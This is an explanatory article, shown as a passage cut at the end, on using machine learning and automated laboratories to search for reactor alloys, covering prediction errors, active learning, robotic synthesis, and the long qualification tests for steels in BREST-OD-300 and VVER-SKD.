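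Each test will also reject some good alloys by mistake. If each test wrongly removes 10% of the good alloys that reach it, four tests in a row will remove about a third of them. This is usually acceptable when the search starts with 250,000 recipes, because other good ones should remain.

Overestimating an alloy's strength is a more serious mistake than underestimating it. Suppose all 250,000 alloys had the same strength, 500 MPa, and the predictions had independent random errors of around 20 MPa. Most predictions would fall between 460 and 540 MPa, but the highest of so many would be around 590 MPa by chance. The software would recommend that alloy as 90 MPa stronger than the average, although it would be no stronger than the rest.

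Real searches are not this bad, because some alloys really are better and errors for similar recipes tend to be similar. Still, the alloy at the top of a long list of uncertain predictions will usually turn out weaker than predicted, and a longer list makes the gap larger. So the laboratory check that Abakumov mentioned is a more important result than the number of variants. It would be more informative if Rosatom published both the predicted and measured properties, ideally for a few runners-up as well.

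### Choosing what to make next

A laboratory that can make several alloys can use active learning, in which the model chooses the next experiment and researchers update the model with the result. The choice depends on how uncertain each prediction is as well as how high it is, so the laboratory doesn't have to start with the highest prediction.

A common way to combine the two is a score called expected improvement:

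EI = (m − b)F(z) + s f(z), with z = (m − b)/s.

- m is the predicted strength of the candidate.
- b is the best strength that anyone has measured so far.
- s is the uncertainty of the prediction, as a standard deviation.
- z is the gap between m and b, in units of that uncertainty.
- F(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable (the usual bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) is below z. Here it equals the chance that the candidate beats the record.
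- f(z) is the height of the same bell curve at z.

The result is the average amount by which the candidate would beat the record, counting any failure to beat it as zero. Suppose the best alloy so far has a strength of 500 MPa, and there are two candidates for the next experiment.

| | Predicted strength (MPa) | Uncertainty (MPa) | z | F(z) | f(z) | EI (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 510 | 5 | 2 | 0.977 | 0.054 | 10.0 |
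| Candidate B | 490 | 40 | −0.25 | 0.401 | 0.387 | 11.5 |

The laboratory should make candidate B first, even though its predicted strength is below the record. Candidate A would almost certainly beat the record, but only by about 10 MPa. Candidate B has a 40% chance of beating it, and when it does, the average gain is about 29 MPa. A failure would also be useful, since it would add data in a region where the model had little.

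The order depends heavily on the uncertainty. If B's uncertainty were 30 MPa instead of 40, its score would drop to 7.6, and A would go first. The laboratory will test strange recipes if the model's uncertainty estimates are too high, and small variations on the current best if they are too low.

The formula also ignores the possibility that a sample will be unusable. A simple correction is to multiply the score by the chance that the alloy meets the other requirements. If A has a 95% chance of coming out without cracks and B only 60%, the scores become 9.5 and 6.9, and the order reverses. *A BRAVE Alloy Design Campaign (Bayesian Risk-aware Alloy discoVery and Exploration)* (2026) is part of a growing body of research that accounts for risk when choosing experiments.

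Rosatom hopes its synthesis line will make up to ten compositions a day, but the ten highest-scoring recipes would probably be nearly identical. One remedy is to choose the first recipe, enter its predicted strength as if it were a measurement, and recalculate the scores. This reduces the uncertainty around that recipe, so the software next chooses a less similar one.

Researchers already use active learning to look for alloys that must survive harsh conditions. *Active Learning Discovery of High Temperature Oxidation Resistant Refractory Complex Concentrated Alloys* (2025) applies it to mixtures of metals with very high melting points. Rosatom's descriptions of its own search don't include this kind of feedback. Active learning would suit the pilot complex, though, because the method needs a steady supply of new samples.

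### Where the predictions fail

The most common problem is a lack of data. Dremov's abstract describes databases of material properties as usually incomplete and inconsistent, with no data at all for materials that don't exist yet. One laboratory may measure strength at room temperature and another at 550 °C, or they may use bars of different shapes. The database at Sarov could help by recording how each piece was made, but it can't fill in missing measurements.

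Models are also unreliable for compositions unlike those in their training data. A standard random forest predicts strength by averaging values from that data, so if the strongest steel in it reached 700 MPa, the model will never predict 750, even for an alloy that strong. A linear model can predict values beyond its data, but it assumes that trends continue. If strength rose with chromium content up to 14%, it will predict that strength keeps rising at 40%, where the alloy could be too brittle to use. Physical models also become less accurate as elements are added. Dremov lists this as a main problem in designing steels by computer, and his institute hopes to reduce it by improving its machine-learned descriptions of the forces between atoms.

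Radiation damage is probably the hardest property of a reactor material to predict. Measuring it normally means leaving samples in a reactor for months or years and then handling radioactive metal, so there are few experiments to learn from. In *Advanced machine learning analysis of radiation hardening in reduced-activation ferritic/martensitic steels*, Wang, Tao and colleagues had to gather results from 1985 to 2024 to train models of how radiation hardens one class of steel. They name seven series of steels in this dataset. A model can learn a lot from these results about how temperature and radiation dose affect those steels, but much less about the effect of doubling the tungsten.

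Swelling is another example. Fast neutrons knock atoms out of place, and the gaps they leave can gather into tiny holes that make the metal expand. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Void Swelling Prediction* (2026) cites several recent studies that cover only type 316 stainless steel. A model of one steel can help an operator decide when to replace a part, but it is little use for ranking 250,000 compositions.

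High reported accuracy doesn't remove this problem. In 2024 VNIIA and the Moscow university MISIS announced neural networks that predict defects in reactor steel under fast neutrons. www1.ru's *В Москве адаптировали нейросети для прогнозирования дефектов в стали для АЭС* (2024), citing the university's press service, put the accuracy at about 98.9%. That could be an excellent result for steels and doses similar to those in the training data, but it wouldn't show that the networks are as accurate for a new alloy.

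A better approach is to give each prediction a margin of error that researchers have checked. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Void Swelling Prediction* uses a method called conformal prediction. In its simplest form, a researcher sets aside 100 measured cases and compares them with the model's predictions. If 90 of the predictions are within 0.8 percentage points of the measured swelling, she can attach a margin of roughly 0.8 points to the next prediction and expect the true value to fall within it about nine times in ten. This only works if the next case resembles those 100. New alloys often don't, so the margin is least reliable for the compositions that a search is meant to find.

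Ion beams could provide some of the missing data much faster than a reactor. Margolin and colleagues have proposed methods for estimating swelling, hardening and other damage from small samples bombarded with ions, including for the conditions in a supercritical-water reactor. They also had to work out how to choose beam conditions equivalent to a given neutron exposure, because ions and neutrons damage steel differently. Dub is a co-author, so Rosatom clearly knows about this option. If it tested a few dozen varied alloys this way, the surrogate model would have some evidence about how radiation damage depends on composition.

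## How can machines make and test an alloy?

Once software has picked a composition, a laboratory has to make the alloy and test it. Machines can already do most of the individual steps. Connecting these steps is harder, partly because instruments from different manufacturers rarely work together and a fault in an early step can look like a property of the alloy in a later one.

An alloy of 60% iron, 20% chromium, 10% manganese and 10% nickel by weight is related to the stainless steel used in kitchen sinks. Before a model can learn from this alloy, a lab has to weigh and melt the metals, heat-treat and polish the sample, and take several measurements.

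### Weighing the metals

Weighing metals by hand is one of the slowest parts of making an alloy, so it is an obvious step to automate. *Orchestration of Heterogeneous Experimental Machines via ROS2 for Automated Bulk Intermetallic Synthesis* (Wang, Terashima and Takano, 2025) describes a system in Tsukuba, Japan, that does this with a robot arm. The arm takes a container of one metal from a rack that holds up to 20 and fits it to an electronic balance, which releases metal until the weight is right. Then the arm fetches the next metal.

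Powder finer than about 0.1 mm can clog the outlet or scatter during melting, while pieces larger than 2 mm don't fit through the outlet. The Tsukuba researchers therefore use grains of about 1 mm, but their samples weigh only half a gram, so a single grain can change the composition. The example alloy would need 50 milligrams of manganese, and one grain weighs about 4 milligrams, so one extra grain would raise the manganese content from 10% to 10.7%. A steel with 0.1% carbon would need only half a milligram of carbon, which is less than one grain of graphite. Metallurgists can get around this by adding the carbon in an iron-carbon alloy made beforehand.

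Larger samples also help. AlloyBot, a machine at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has made samples of about 11 to 24 grams. It weighs out pellets and small amounts of wire, according to the supplement to *AlloyBot* (Selvaraj, Boonpetch and colleagues, 2026). The wire presumably makes up the last few hundredths of a gram.

Weighing an ingredient doesn't reveal its impurities. AlloyBot's titanium pellets were certified at 240 parts per million of oxygen, but the researchers measured 750. For one common titanium alloy, this tripled the estimated oxygen content, from 220 to 673 parts per million. Oxygen makes titanium stronger and less ductile, so a model trained on the certified figure could attribute the extra strength to the wrong element. Someone therefore has to check new supplies as well as refill the containers.

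### Melting with an electric arc

An arc melter holds the metal in a water-cooled copper dish and heats it with an electric arc, much as a welder does. The Tsukuba machine pumps out the air and refills the chamber with argon four times, which takes less than three and a half minutes. Before melting the sample, it melts a piece of zirconium to absorb leftover oxygen.

The side of the sample that touches the cold copper may not melt fully, so a motorised arm turns the sample over between melts. In timed trials, the machine melted each sample four times. If the metals still haven't mixed, the composition will vary across a cut surface.

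Evaporation is a particular problem with manganese, which boils at a much lower temperature than the other three metals. The machine weighs the finished sample, so it can detect a loss but not identify what was lost. If the 500-milligram example sample loses 10 milligrams, all of it manganese, its manganese content falls from 10% to 8.2%. If a droplet of well-mixed metal splashes out instead, the composition doesn't change.

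None of this requires AI. A program follows a text file of commands and saves time by overlapping some jobs, such as pumping out the chamber while the arm moves. Wang and colleagues made three samples of a known superconductor this way, and the samples' X-ray patterns were nearly identical. People still had to maintain and restock the machine.

### Melting with a laser

A metal printer can make many alloys side by side. *Multi-principal element alloy discovery using directed energy deposition and machine learning* (Nelaturu, Hattrick-Simpers and colleagues, 2023) describes a printer with four hoppers, holding powdered iron, chromium, manganese and nickel. A screw under each hopper controlled the flow of powder, and argon gas carried the powder into the laser beam. By changing the speeds of the screws, the researchers printed 25 different alloys on one steel plate in four hours, each a block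 of about 10 × 10 × 5 mm.

This method is called directed energy deposition. Rosatom's database focuses on another method, selective laser melting, in which the printer spreads a layer of ready-mixed powder and melts parts of it. A new recipe therefore normally means emptying and cleaning the machine, which would be a lot of work to repeat for each of the ten compositions a day that Rosatom hopes for. Blown powder seems better suited to discovering alloys, but Rosatom has not said which method its line uses.

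The Wisconsin team had to calibrate the printer first. They printed 25 blocks of a single composition at different laser powers and speeds, and kept the settings that gave the most accurate shape. They printed another 25 blocks to deal with unmelted chromium. Chromium melts at about 1,900 °C, only about 150 degrees below the boiling point of manganese, so too little heat leaves grains of chromium in the metal and too much boils off manganese. The team looked for leftover grains under an electron microscope. They chose to pass a 500-watt laser over each layer three more times, which melted nearly all the chromium without spoiling the shape.

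They also had to work out how much of each powder ended up in the sample, since some misses the melted pool and some evaporates. In a simplified form, by weight, the calculation is

w_i = r_i m_i / (r_1 m_1 + r_2 m_2 + r_3 m_3 + r_4 m_4).

Here w_i is the share of metal i in the sample, m_i is the rate at which it leaves the hopper, and r_i is the fraction that stays in the sample. If all four metals flow at the same rate but 20% of the manganese is lost, and none of the other metals, the sample will contain 0.8/3.8, or 21%, manganese instead of 25%. Increasing the manganese flow by a quarter corrects this. The team estimated each r_i by printing several batches and comparing the measured compositions with the intended ones.

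After calibration, every element was within five percentage points of its target, counted by atoms. That is accurate enough to explore a wide range of alloys, but not to make fine adjustments. In the illustrative grid of 248,832 steels, neighbouring recipes differed by only half a percentage point of chromium. A sample that misses its target is still useful if the model receives its measured composition, though it may not test what the laboratory intended. *Active Learning for Rapid Targeted Synthesis of Compositionally Complex Alloys* (Johnson, Mishra and Mehta, 2024) applies active learning to the problem of hitting a chosen composition.

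Printing can also leave pores and cracks. Too little laser energy leaves gaps between layers, and too much can trap bubbles of vapour. Both show up as holes on a polished surface. Cracks form because the metal shrinks unevenly as it cools, and they don't necessarily mean that the alloy is bad. In *Crack-Mitigating Strategy in Directed Energy Deposition of Refractory Complex Concentrated CrNbTiZr Alloy*, researchers got rid of stress-related defects by changing how they deposited the metal. *Discovery of Feasible 3D Printing Configurations for Metal Alloys* (2026) describes a search for printer settings that produced the first high-quality prints of GRCop-42, a copper alloy for rocket engines, on widely available infrared-laser machines. A laboratory that tried only one setting for each recipe would reject some good alloys.

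### Heat treatment, cutting and polishing

Newly printed blocks contain internal stresses and small variations in composition. The Wisconsin team reduced both by heating the blocks in a vacuum at 1,000 °C for 24 hours. They put two plates, holding 50 alloys in total, in the furnace at once.

A furnace can follow a temperature programme by itself, but all the alloys in a batch get the same programme. Many steels with about 12% chromium need rapid cooling and then a second heating at a lower temperature. They could look like poor materials after the slow cooling that suits a nickel-rich alloy, so a metallurgist still has to decide which alloys can share a furnace.

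The team then levelled the blocks with an electrical wire cutter, ground them with increasingly fine paper and polished them while they were still attached to the plate. In some of the alloys, polishing tore out particles less than a thousandth of a millimetre across and left pits. Software that counted dark spots might wrongly classify these pits as pores from printing, but the researchers recognised them by the wavy scratches around them.

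Robots can do these jobs too, but the work is at an earlier stage than automated melting. In *Toward an Autonomous Laboratory for Accelerated Alloy Discovery*, Wanni, Mishra and Fensin report progress on a platform that combines melting, machining, heat treatment, polishing, microscopy and mechanical testing.

### Measuring composition, structure and hardness

An electron microscope can measure the composition of the polished sample. Its beam makes each element emit X-rays with particular energies, and a detector counts them. The method works well for the 20% chromium in the example alloy, but poorly for small amounts of carbon or traces of cobalt, both of which matter in reactor steel. Measuring those usually requires burning or dissolving a piece of the sample.

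X-ray diffraction identifies an alloy's phases from the angles at which its crystals reflect X-rays. The Wisconsin instrument moved from block to block and measured 25 alloys in 100 minutes with nobody present. Most of them had the predicted phases, and the few exceptions could help researchers correct CALPHAD's data.

Software is also taking over the interpretation. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) cites a model that estimates the amounts of different phases about 100 times faster than the standard fitting method. The paper proposes accepting these estimates only when their uncertainty is low, and making a real measurement otherwise. A laboratory looking for unusual alloys would probably still need many real measurements.

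To measure hardness, a machine presses a small diamond pyramid into the metal, and a camera or a technician measures the dent. The Vickers hardness is

HV = 1.854 F/d²,

where F is the load in kilograms-force and d is the average diagonal of the dent in millimetres. With a load of 0.05 kilograms, an alloy with a hardness of 200 has a dent about 0.0215 mm across. Misreading this by a thousandth of a millimetre would change the result to about 183 or 220. A hidden pore can also make the metal seem softer than it is. Laboratories therefore make several dents and look at how much the results vary.

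A hardness test is quick and needs only a small flat surface, which makes it popular in automated laboratories. Harder metals are usually stronger, but they can also be brittle, which this test doesn't measure. A tensile test would show how far the metal stretches before it breaks, but a person or another machine has to cut a suitable bar first.

Some corrosion tests can start from the same kind of plate. *Integrated High‐Throughput and Machine Learning Methods to Accelerate Discovery* describes printing 25 alloys at a time to find metals that resist molten salt, a possible reactor coolant.

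### Returning the result to the model

The record for the example alloy should include its measured composition, printer settings, heat treatment and phases, as well as its hardness. If the record gives 10% manganese for a sample that contains 8%, the model will learn the wrong relationship between composition and hardness. The data should also include samples that cracked, or the model may keep proposing alloys that can't be printed.

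Nelaturu and colleagues completed one such round. They trained a model on 83 alloys with a single type of crystal structure, predicted the hardness of 788 others, and made 42 of them. The average hardness rose from 208 in the first batch to 239 in the second. Four of the new alloys were harder than the first batch's best of 282, and the hardest reached 311.

The model was much worse at predicting the hardness of individual alloys in the second batch. Its predictions had an R² of −0.3, so guessing the batch's average for every alloy would have given a smaller total squared error. Poor predictions were to be expected because the researchers had deliberately included alloys about which the model was uncertain. The model still pointed them towards harder alloys in general.

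The researchers called their method a closed loop but described autonomous systems as a future possibility. UW–Madison now describes AlloyBot as a laboratory that will combine robotic preparation, automatic measurement and AI. In August 2026, Texas A&M Engineering (2026) announced funding for what it called the first self-driving metallurgy laboratory open to outside users.

### Why a small printed sample can be misleading

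Even a perfect measurement of a printed sample may say little about a large forging with the same composition. Printed metal can cool by thousands or even a million degrees per second, so its crystals have little time to grow. Smaller crystals usually make a metal stronger, because their boundaries obstruct the movements that let it deform. A common approximation is

σ = σ₀ + k/√d,

where σ is the yield strength, d is the average crystal size, and σ₀ and k are constants for the material. With σ₀ at 150 megapascals and k at 0.3 MPa·√m, crystals 0.1 mm across give a strength of 180 megapascals. Crystals a hundred times smaller give 450. The composition is identical in both cases.

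Real differences in strength can be just as large. *Delineating Oxidation Aspects of an Additively Manufactured Nanoprecipitation-Strengthened Al0.2Co1.5CrFeNi1.5Ti0.3 High-Entropy Alloy* reports that printing one six-metal alloy made it roughly 300–400 megapascals stronger than cast or wrought versions. That gain is more than the minimum yield strength of common stainless steel.

Forging also involves hammering or pressing hot metal, which closes pores and breaks up the crystals that formed when it solidified, and manufacturers usually heat-treat the piece afterwards. According to PSI's *Machine Learning Accelerates Alloy Design for Additive Manufacturing*, printed parts typically go into use without such treatment, so their structure depends almost entirely on the composition and the printing process.

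Thickness also affects cooling. If conduction inside the metal limits how fast it cools, the time for the centre to cool rises with the square of the thickness. A piece 300 mm thick would take 3,600 times as long as a 5 mm sample, or more than an hour instead of a second or two. That could be long enough for the brittle sigma phase to form in its centre, even though the small sample had none.

Heat treatment can make a printed sample more like a forging, but not identical to one. A laboratory can still use small samples to reject alloys with obvious problems, then make larger pieces of the best candidates by the intended method. Using a 5% difference in hardness between printed samples to choose between two forging steels would be riskier.

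### How long would 250,000 alloys take?

Making all 250,000 alloys in Rosatom's computer search would take about 68 years at ten a day, working every day. Radical AI, a New York company, can make and characterise more than 25 alloys a day in its laboratory, according to *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). At 25 a day, the job would still take about 27 years.

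The Wisconsin figures show how much the slowest step matters. This is how long each step would take for 250,000 alloys if one machine of each kind ran continuously.

| Step | Alloys per batch | Time per batch | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | 25 | 4 hours | 4.6 years |
| Heat treatment | 50 | 24 hours | 13.7 years |
| X-ray diffraction | 25 | 100 minutes | 1.9 years |

A faster printer wouldn't help this laboratory much, because samples would wait longer for the furnace. More furnaces would help, but choosing candidates better would help far more. Doubling the rate from ten samples a day to twenty would cut the 68 years to 34, while software that correctly discarded 99% of the candidates would cut the time to 250 days.

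A closed loop also depends on how quickly results come back. If making and testing an alloy takes three days, a laboratory that starts ten a day will have begun about 30 before it gets the first result. It could wait for each batch's results to choose the next alloys better, or keep the machines busy and accept that some of the work will be redundant.

### The University of Toronto's search

In 2026 a University of Toronto team led by Yu Zou reported a working closed loop for printed alloys in the journal npj Advanced Manufacturing. The team looked for alloys of nickel, cobalt and chromium that would stay hard or resist oxidation at high temperatures. In whole-number percentages, the three metals can be combined in 5,151 ways, including recipes that leave out one or two of them. That is a much smaller search than Rosatom's, but still more alloys than a team would want to make.

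A year earlier, Zou and the paper's lead author, Ajay Talbot, had described some of the groundwork in *Design of New NiCoCr Alloys for Additive Manufacturing through High-Throughput Experiments* (2025). They printed several compositions on one plate and identified regions where alloys were unprintable or prone to hot cracking. Hot cracks form when nearly solid metal shrinks and tears apart along the last films of liquid.

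Gaulin's *AI-Driven Lab Discovers 3D-Printable Alloys for Extreme Heat* gives the fullest account of the experiment. The team tried 90 combinations of laser power, scanning speed and powder feed rate to find settings that gave dense, stable metal. The search for new alloys began with experimental data on 27 alloys. The model represented them using 21 quantities related to their thermodynamics, phases and properties, then selected new compositions to print and test.

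The search went through six rounds of active learning. Some focused on alloys that were likely to print well, while others took more risks to find harder ones. When one candidate cracked, the team added the failure to the data, and the search moved towards compositions that were easier to print. U of T Engineering's *Self-driving lab leverages AI to develop tough new 3D-printable metal alloys* says the process took a few weeks and the laboratory needed "minimal human intervention", so people presumably still did some of the work. Neither account gives the total number of alloys made.

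The search produced six printable alloys that were about 40% harder at room temperature than an alloy with equal proportions of the three metals. Two did especially well in higher-temperature tests against Inconel 625, a nickel-based alloy that engineers use in demanding conditions.

| Composition | Test | Result compared with Inconel 625 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% nickel, 62% cobalt, 26% chromium | Hardness at 600 °C | 4.4% harder |
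| 36% nickel, 14% cobalt, 50% chromium | Oxidation at 1,000 °C | 84.6% less mass gain |

The first alloy was also 46.2% harder at 600 °C than the equal-proportion alloy. The two hardness figures imply that Inconel 625 was about 40% harder than the equal-proportion alloy, so most of the improvement only matched an existing material. The first alloy's 4.4% advantage over Inconel 625 is small for a hardness test. To judge whether it is real, a metallurgist would need to know how much repeated measurements varied, and would also want to know whether the Inconel was printed or forged.

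The oxidation result is more impressive. A metal gains weight as it oxidises because it takes up oxygen from the air, and the new alloy gained only about 15% as much per square centimetre as Inconel. Mass gain can understate the damage if oxide flakes off or evaporates, as chromium oxide can at such temperatures, but the difference is large enough to justify longer tests.

Gaulin notes that the study did not test ductility or fatigue life, the number of loading cycles a material survives. Both would matter in a jet engine, one of the team's intended uses. Zou also mentioned steam generators in nuclear power plants, but an alloy with 62% cobalt would be a poor choice there because corrosion can carry cobalt into the core, where it becomes radioactive. The cobalt limit for a reactor material would exclude the hardest part of the range the Toronto team explored.

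## What must a new alloy pass before it goes into a reactor?

An alloy that prints without cracks and stays hard at 600 °C has passed only the quickest tests. A reactor part also has to withstand neutrons, hot coolant and constant load, and some of the damage they cause takes years to appear. Developing and approving a steel for fuel cladding or other parts near the fuel typically takes 10 to 20 years. Abakumov acknowledged that much research remains on the alloy that Rosatom's software chose from about 250,000 variants. He told RIA Novosti only that AI had greatly shortened the preparatory stage.

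### Hot lead and fast neutrons

Liquid lead will enter the core of BREST-OD-300 at about 420 °C and leave at about 535 °C (Lemekhov, Moiseev and colleagues, 2019, *Current state of development and justification of fast neutron reactor*). The lead's pressure will be at most 1.17 MPa, so heat, corrosion and radiation are more serious problems than bursting. The cladding will be hotter than the lead around it because the heat comes from the fuel inside. Naumenko, Leontyeva-Smirnova and colleagues (2018, *Mechanical properties, corrosion resistance and technological development of steel EP 823*) give its operating temperature as 670 °C.

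The cladding has to last only as long as the fuel stays in the core, which is much shorter than the reactor's design life of at least 30 years. Fuel will spend five or six years in the core, and operators will replace part of it about every 10 months, according to World Nuclear News' *Key equipment installed in BREST-OD-300 turbine hall* (2026).

Engineers measure the dose of fast neutrons in displacements per atom (dpa), the average number of times neutrons knock each atom out of its place in the crystal. Nearly all the displaced atoms settle into a vacant place within a tiny fraction of a second, so steel can survive a dose of 100 dpa. The small share that don't settle cause hardening, brittleness and swelling.

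Engineers calculate the dose instead of measuring it directly. In its simplest form, the calculation is

D = φσt,

where D is the dose in dpa, φ is the number of neutrons crossing each square centimetre per second, t is the time in seconds, and σ is the displacement cross-section, which expresses how readily those neutrons displace atoms. Lemekhov and colleagues give a maximum φ of 3.5 × 10¹⁵ for BREST-OD-300. With a σ of 3 × 10⁻²² square centimetres, a reasonable value for steel in a fast reactor, the dose is about 33 dpa per year at full power. The cladding would reach its design maximum of 140 dpa in a little over four years, which roughly matches the time the fuel will spend in the core.

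Lead corrodes the steel at the same time. A thin oxide film protects the metal, but only if the lead contains the right amount of dissolved oxygen. Troyanov and Askhadullin, of Rosatom's physics institute in Obninsk, explain in a conference abstract that the film breaks down if there is too little oxygen and becomes thick and loose if there is too much. Iron from the steel slowly moves through the film into the lead and uses up the oxygen, so operators have to keep measuring the oxygen and adding more. Naumenko and colleagues tested steel in lead containing roughly 10 to 40 parts per billion of oxygen.

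Some Russian specialists doubt that any steel is good enough for this kind of reactor. V. M. Chernov, of Rosatom's materials institute VNIINM, writes that BREST-OD-300 and its successors need materials that withstand more than 200 dpa and 700 °C. He considers steel a high-risk choice for those conditions and prefers alloys of metals such as vanadium. The designers' limit of 140 dpa is less demanding, so the disagreement is mainly about later cores, where Rosatom would like to keep fuel longer. If Chernov is right, even a very good search limited to steels would miss the better materials.

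### Water above its critical pressure

The main circuit of the VVER-SKD will hold water at more than 27.5 MPa, Dub said in *Запас сверхпрочности*, an interview for the magazine Expert (Shirokov, 2026). That is about 70% more than in a current VVER, Russia's standard pressurised-water reactor. He said parts must stay strong under this pressure for a service life of 60 years.

The water will also be much hotter. Dub and Risovany (2019) list a maximum of 550 °C for supercritical-water reactors in general, whereas current VVERs operate at 320–350 °C. *Новые материалы для ядерной энергетики* (Dub and Rudskoy, 2021) includes an example calculation for irradiation at 380 °C and 600 °C of the VVER-SKD's internals (the steel structures around its core).

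Rosatom doesn't appear to have published a design dose for these internals. Dub and Rudskoy describe 200 dpa as beyond the material's service life in real conditions, so the design dose must be lower. The vessel is further from the fuel and probably needs to withstand less than 1 dpa, but nobody can replace it after five years.

Corrosion test results for this reactor also depend on what the operators dissolve in the water. Kharitonova and Tyapkov (2024) reviewed unsolved problems in choosing and justifying the water chemistry for VVER-SKD. A change in the chemistry could mean repeating some of the tests.

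### The usual order of tests

Before a new alloy can be used in a reactor, it must pass qualification, a set of tests and approvals. Dub and Rudskoy describe Rosatom's approach as a pyramid, in which computer modelling narrows down a large number of options, accelerated tests compare the remaining candidates, and the final choice goes through a full programme approved by Rostekhnadzor, Russia's nuclear regulator.

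The durations below are rough estimates for cladding or another heavily irradiated part.

| Stage | Usual duration | What can run in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory strength and corrosion tests | 1–3 years | The first creep tests |
| Creep tests | 3–10 years | Irradiation and manufacturing trials |
| Irradiation in a reactor | 3–10 years | Creep tests and manufacturing trials |
| Examination after irradiation | 1–2 years | The last creep tests |
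| Welding and full-size manufacture | 2–5 years | Creep tests and irradiation |
| Entry into design codes | 1–3 years | Drafting can start early, but approval needs the final data |

EP823, the cladding steel for BREST-OD-300, is a good example of what these stages involve.

#### Strength and corrosion

VNIINM pulled apart samples of EP823 at temperatures from 20 °C to 700 °C and above. It tested bars, tubes, sheet, wire and thin tape separately, because each goes through different rolling and heat treatment. The institute in Obninsk kept samples in flowing lead at 425–670 °C for about 15,000 hours, or 21 months. The oxide film grew no thicker than 15 micrometres, compared with a limit of 50, and the lead had not dissolved the steel.

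Even 15,000 hours is short compared with the life of a permanent part, so engineers have to extrapolate. Shutko, Marchenkov and Arkhipov (2019), in *Research of corrosion behaviour of steam generator tubes for lead-cooled power unit*, studied EP302M, the steel for the tubes in which heat from the lead turns water into steam. After 1,000 hours in steam at 525 °C, its oxide film was 0.005–0.007 mm thick. If the film slows its own growth, so that its thickness rises with the square root of time, it will be about 0.08–0.11 mm thick after 30 years. Growth at a constant rate would give 1.3–1.8 mm, far too much for a tube with a 3 mm wall. The researchers allowed 0.1 mm each for 30 years of corrosion in steam and in lead, which is sensible only if the growth keeps slowing.

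#### Creep

Creep is slow, permanent stretching under a constant load. It matters in hot steel, where a short test can overestimate long-term strength several times over. Naumenko and colleagues report that irradiated plates of EP823 broke at 213 MPa in a short test at 690 °C. For cladding tubes at 670 °C, they give a breaking stress of 51 MPa for a load lasting 3,000 hours and 36.5 MPa for one lasting 20,000 hours. If the same trend continued to 50,000 hours, roughly the time that fuel spends in the core, the breaking stress would be about 31 MPa.

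A laboratory can test many samples at once, but it can't speed up any one test without changing the conditions. Russia's thermal engineering institute, VTI, tested pipe made of EP302M-Sh for a total of about 400,000 hours, or 46 years on a single machine, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Some samples stayed under load for more than 25,000 hours, or nearly three years.

A three-year test covers only a tenth of a 30-year life. Engineers usually don't extrapolate beyond three to five times the length of their longest tests, so creep tests on important steels often continue long after a reactor has started.

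#### Irradiation and examination

Irradiation usually determines how long the cladding programme takes. Dub and Rudskoy write that reaching 200 dpa in a reactor would take more than 5 to 10 years.

Rosatom irradiated 19 experimental fuel assemblies with outer casings of EP823 in BN-600, a working fast reactor in the Urals. The casings reached about 60 dpa. By 2018 VNIINM had strength results for samples irradiated to up to 100 dpa, well below the planned 140, so VNIINM designed removable containers in which samples could stay in BN-600 until they reached the full dose. By 2019 Rosatom had also irradiated more than 400 fuel rods with the planned nitride fuel, and none had leaked.

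After irradiation the samples are highly radioactive. Technicians have to wait for some of the radioactivity to decay, then cut and test the metal by remote control behind thick shielding.

Examining irradiated cladding can reveal problems that tests outside a reactor miss. According to *Corrosion resistance of chromium coating on the inner surface of EP823-Sh steel*, irradiated cladding had corroded unevenly on the inside, where it faced the nitride fuel. The long tests in lead could not have shown this. The researchers proposed coating the inner surface with chromium, which showed no significant corrosion in laboratory tests with simulated fission products (the elements left when uranium and plutonium atoms split). But a coating adds a manufacturing step and needs its own irradiation tests.

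#### Welding and manufacture

Factories must be able to make a new reactor alloy into tubes and join them. Manufacturers made more than 35 types of product from EP823 steel, but the welds were weak points. In impact tests, unwelded steel became brittle below about 20 °C, while welded samples became brittle below about 80 °C. In bending tests, arc welds bent to more than 120 degrees, but laser welds broke at 80 degrees, probably because their crystals were too coarse.

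Thick parts pose different problems from thin tubes. Dub said that keeping the steel's crystals small throughout its thickness was an important condition of success for the VVER-SKD vessel. Some reactor components need hundreds of tonnes of steel, with sulphur and phosphorus limited to thousandths of a percent. Small printed samples do not reliably predict the properties of forgings this large.

#### Design codes

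Finally, the steel has to be added to the design codes, the rules engineers use to calculate how thick a part must be. The codes require a minimum strength for each temperature and the stress the steel can carry for a given number of hours. Developers usually get these values by testing several separately melted batches, since one batch could do well by chance.

Some of this work can be done while the reactor is being designed. Lemekhov and colleagues describe engineers developing BREST-OD-300, its computer programs and new federal rules almost in parallel. But late rules can delay a steel that has already passed its tests. Rosatom's institute TsNIITMASH wants the rules to be developed ahead of new materials, according to Korabel.ru.

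### Ways to shorten the tests

Bombarding steel with ions (charged atoms) from an accelerator saves the most time. Dub and Rudskoy report that Rosatom's accelerator in Obninsk reached 200 dpa in hours. The sample, which can be a disc 12 mm across, usually doesn't become dangerously radioactive, so technicians can examine it soon afterwards.

The main drawback is that the ions stop within a few thousandths of a millimetre of the surface. That layer is much too thin for a normal strength test, so Dub and Rudskoy measure its hardness instead. They use the increase in hardness to estimate the increase in yield strength, and use that to estimate the rise in the temperature below which the steel is brittle. If each extra unit of hardness corresponded to 3 MPa of yield strength, and each extra MPa raised the brittleness temperature by 0.7 °C, an increase of 50 units would mean a rise of 105 °C.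 An error of 10 units in the hardness would change the estimate by 21 °C, before counting any error in the conversions.

Speed also changes the damage. If an accelerator delivers 185 dpa in 50 hours, damage accumulates about a thousand times faster than in the core of BREST-OD-300. Displaced atoms then have less time to move before the next collision. Researchers often raise the temperature to compensate, but no single temperature corrects every effect. Neutrons also create helium inside steel, which encourages swelling. An ordinary ion beam doesn't, so some laboratories add helium with a second beam. Ion tests are therefore very useful for rejecting bad alloys but much less reliable for predicting exactly how a good one will behave.

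A research reactor can also deliver a dose faster than the intended reactor would. Rosatom and the Kurchatov Institute have shown that they can deliver it more than ten times as fast, according to Dub and Rudskoy. This could produce 60 years of vessel damage in six years or less. Faster testing helps much less with the cladding of BREST-OD-300, which will already be in one of the most intense neutron fields any reactor can provide. MBIR, a powerful research reactor that could expand Russia's testing capacity, was still under construction in November 2026, when Prime reported the delivery of its steam turbine.

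Creep tests go faster at higher temperatures. Engineers often compare them with the Larson–Miller parameter,

P = T(20 + log₁₀ t),

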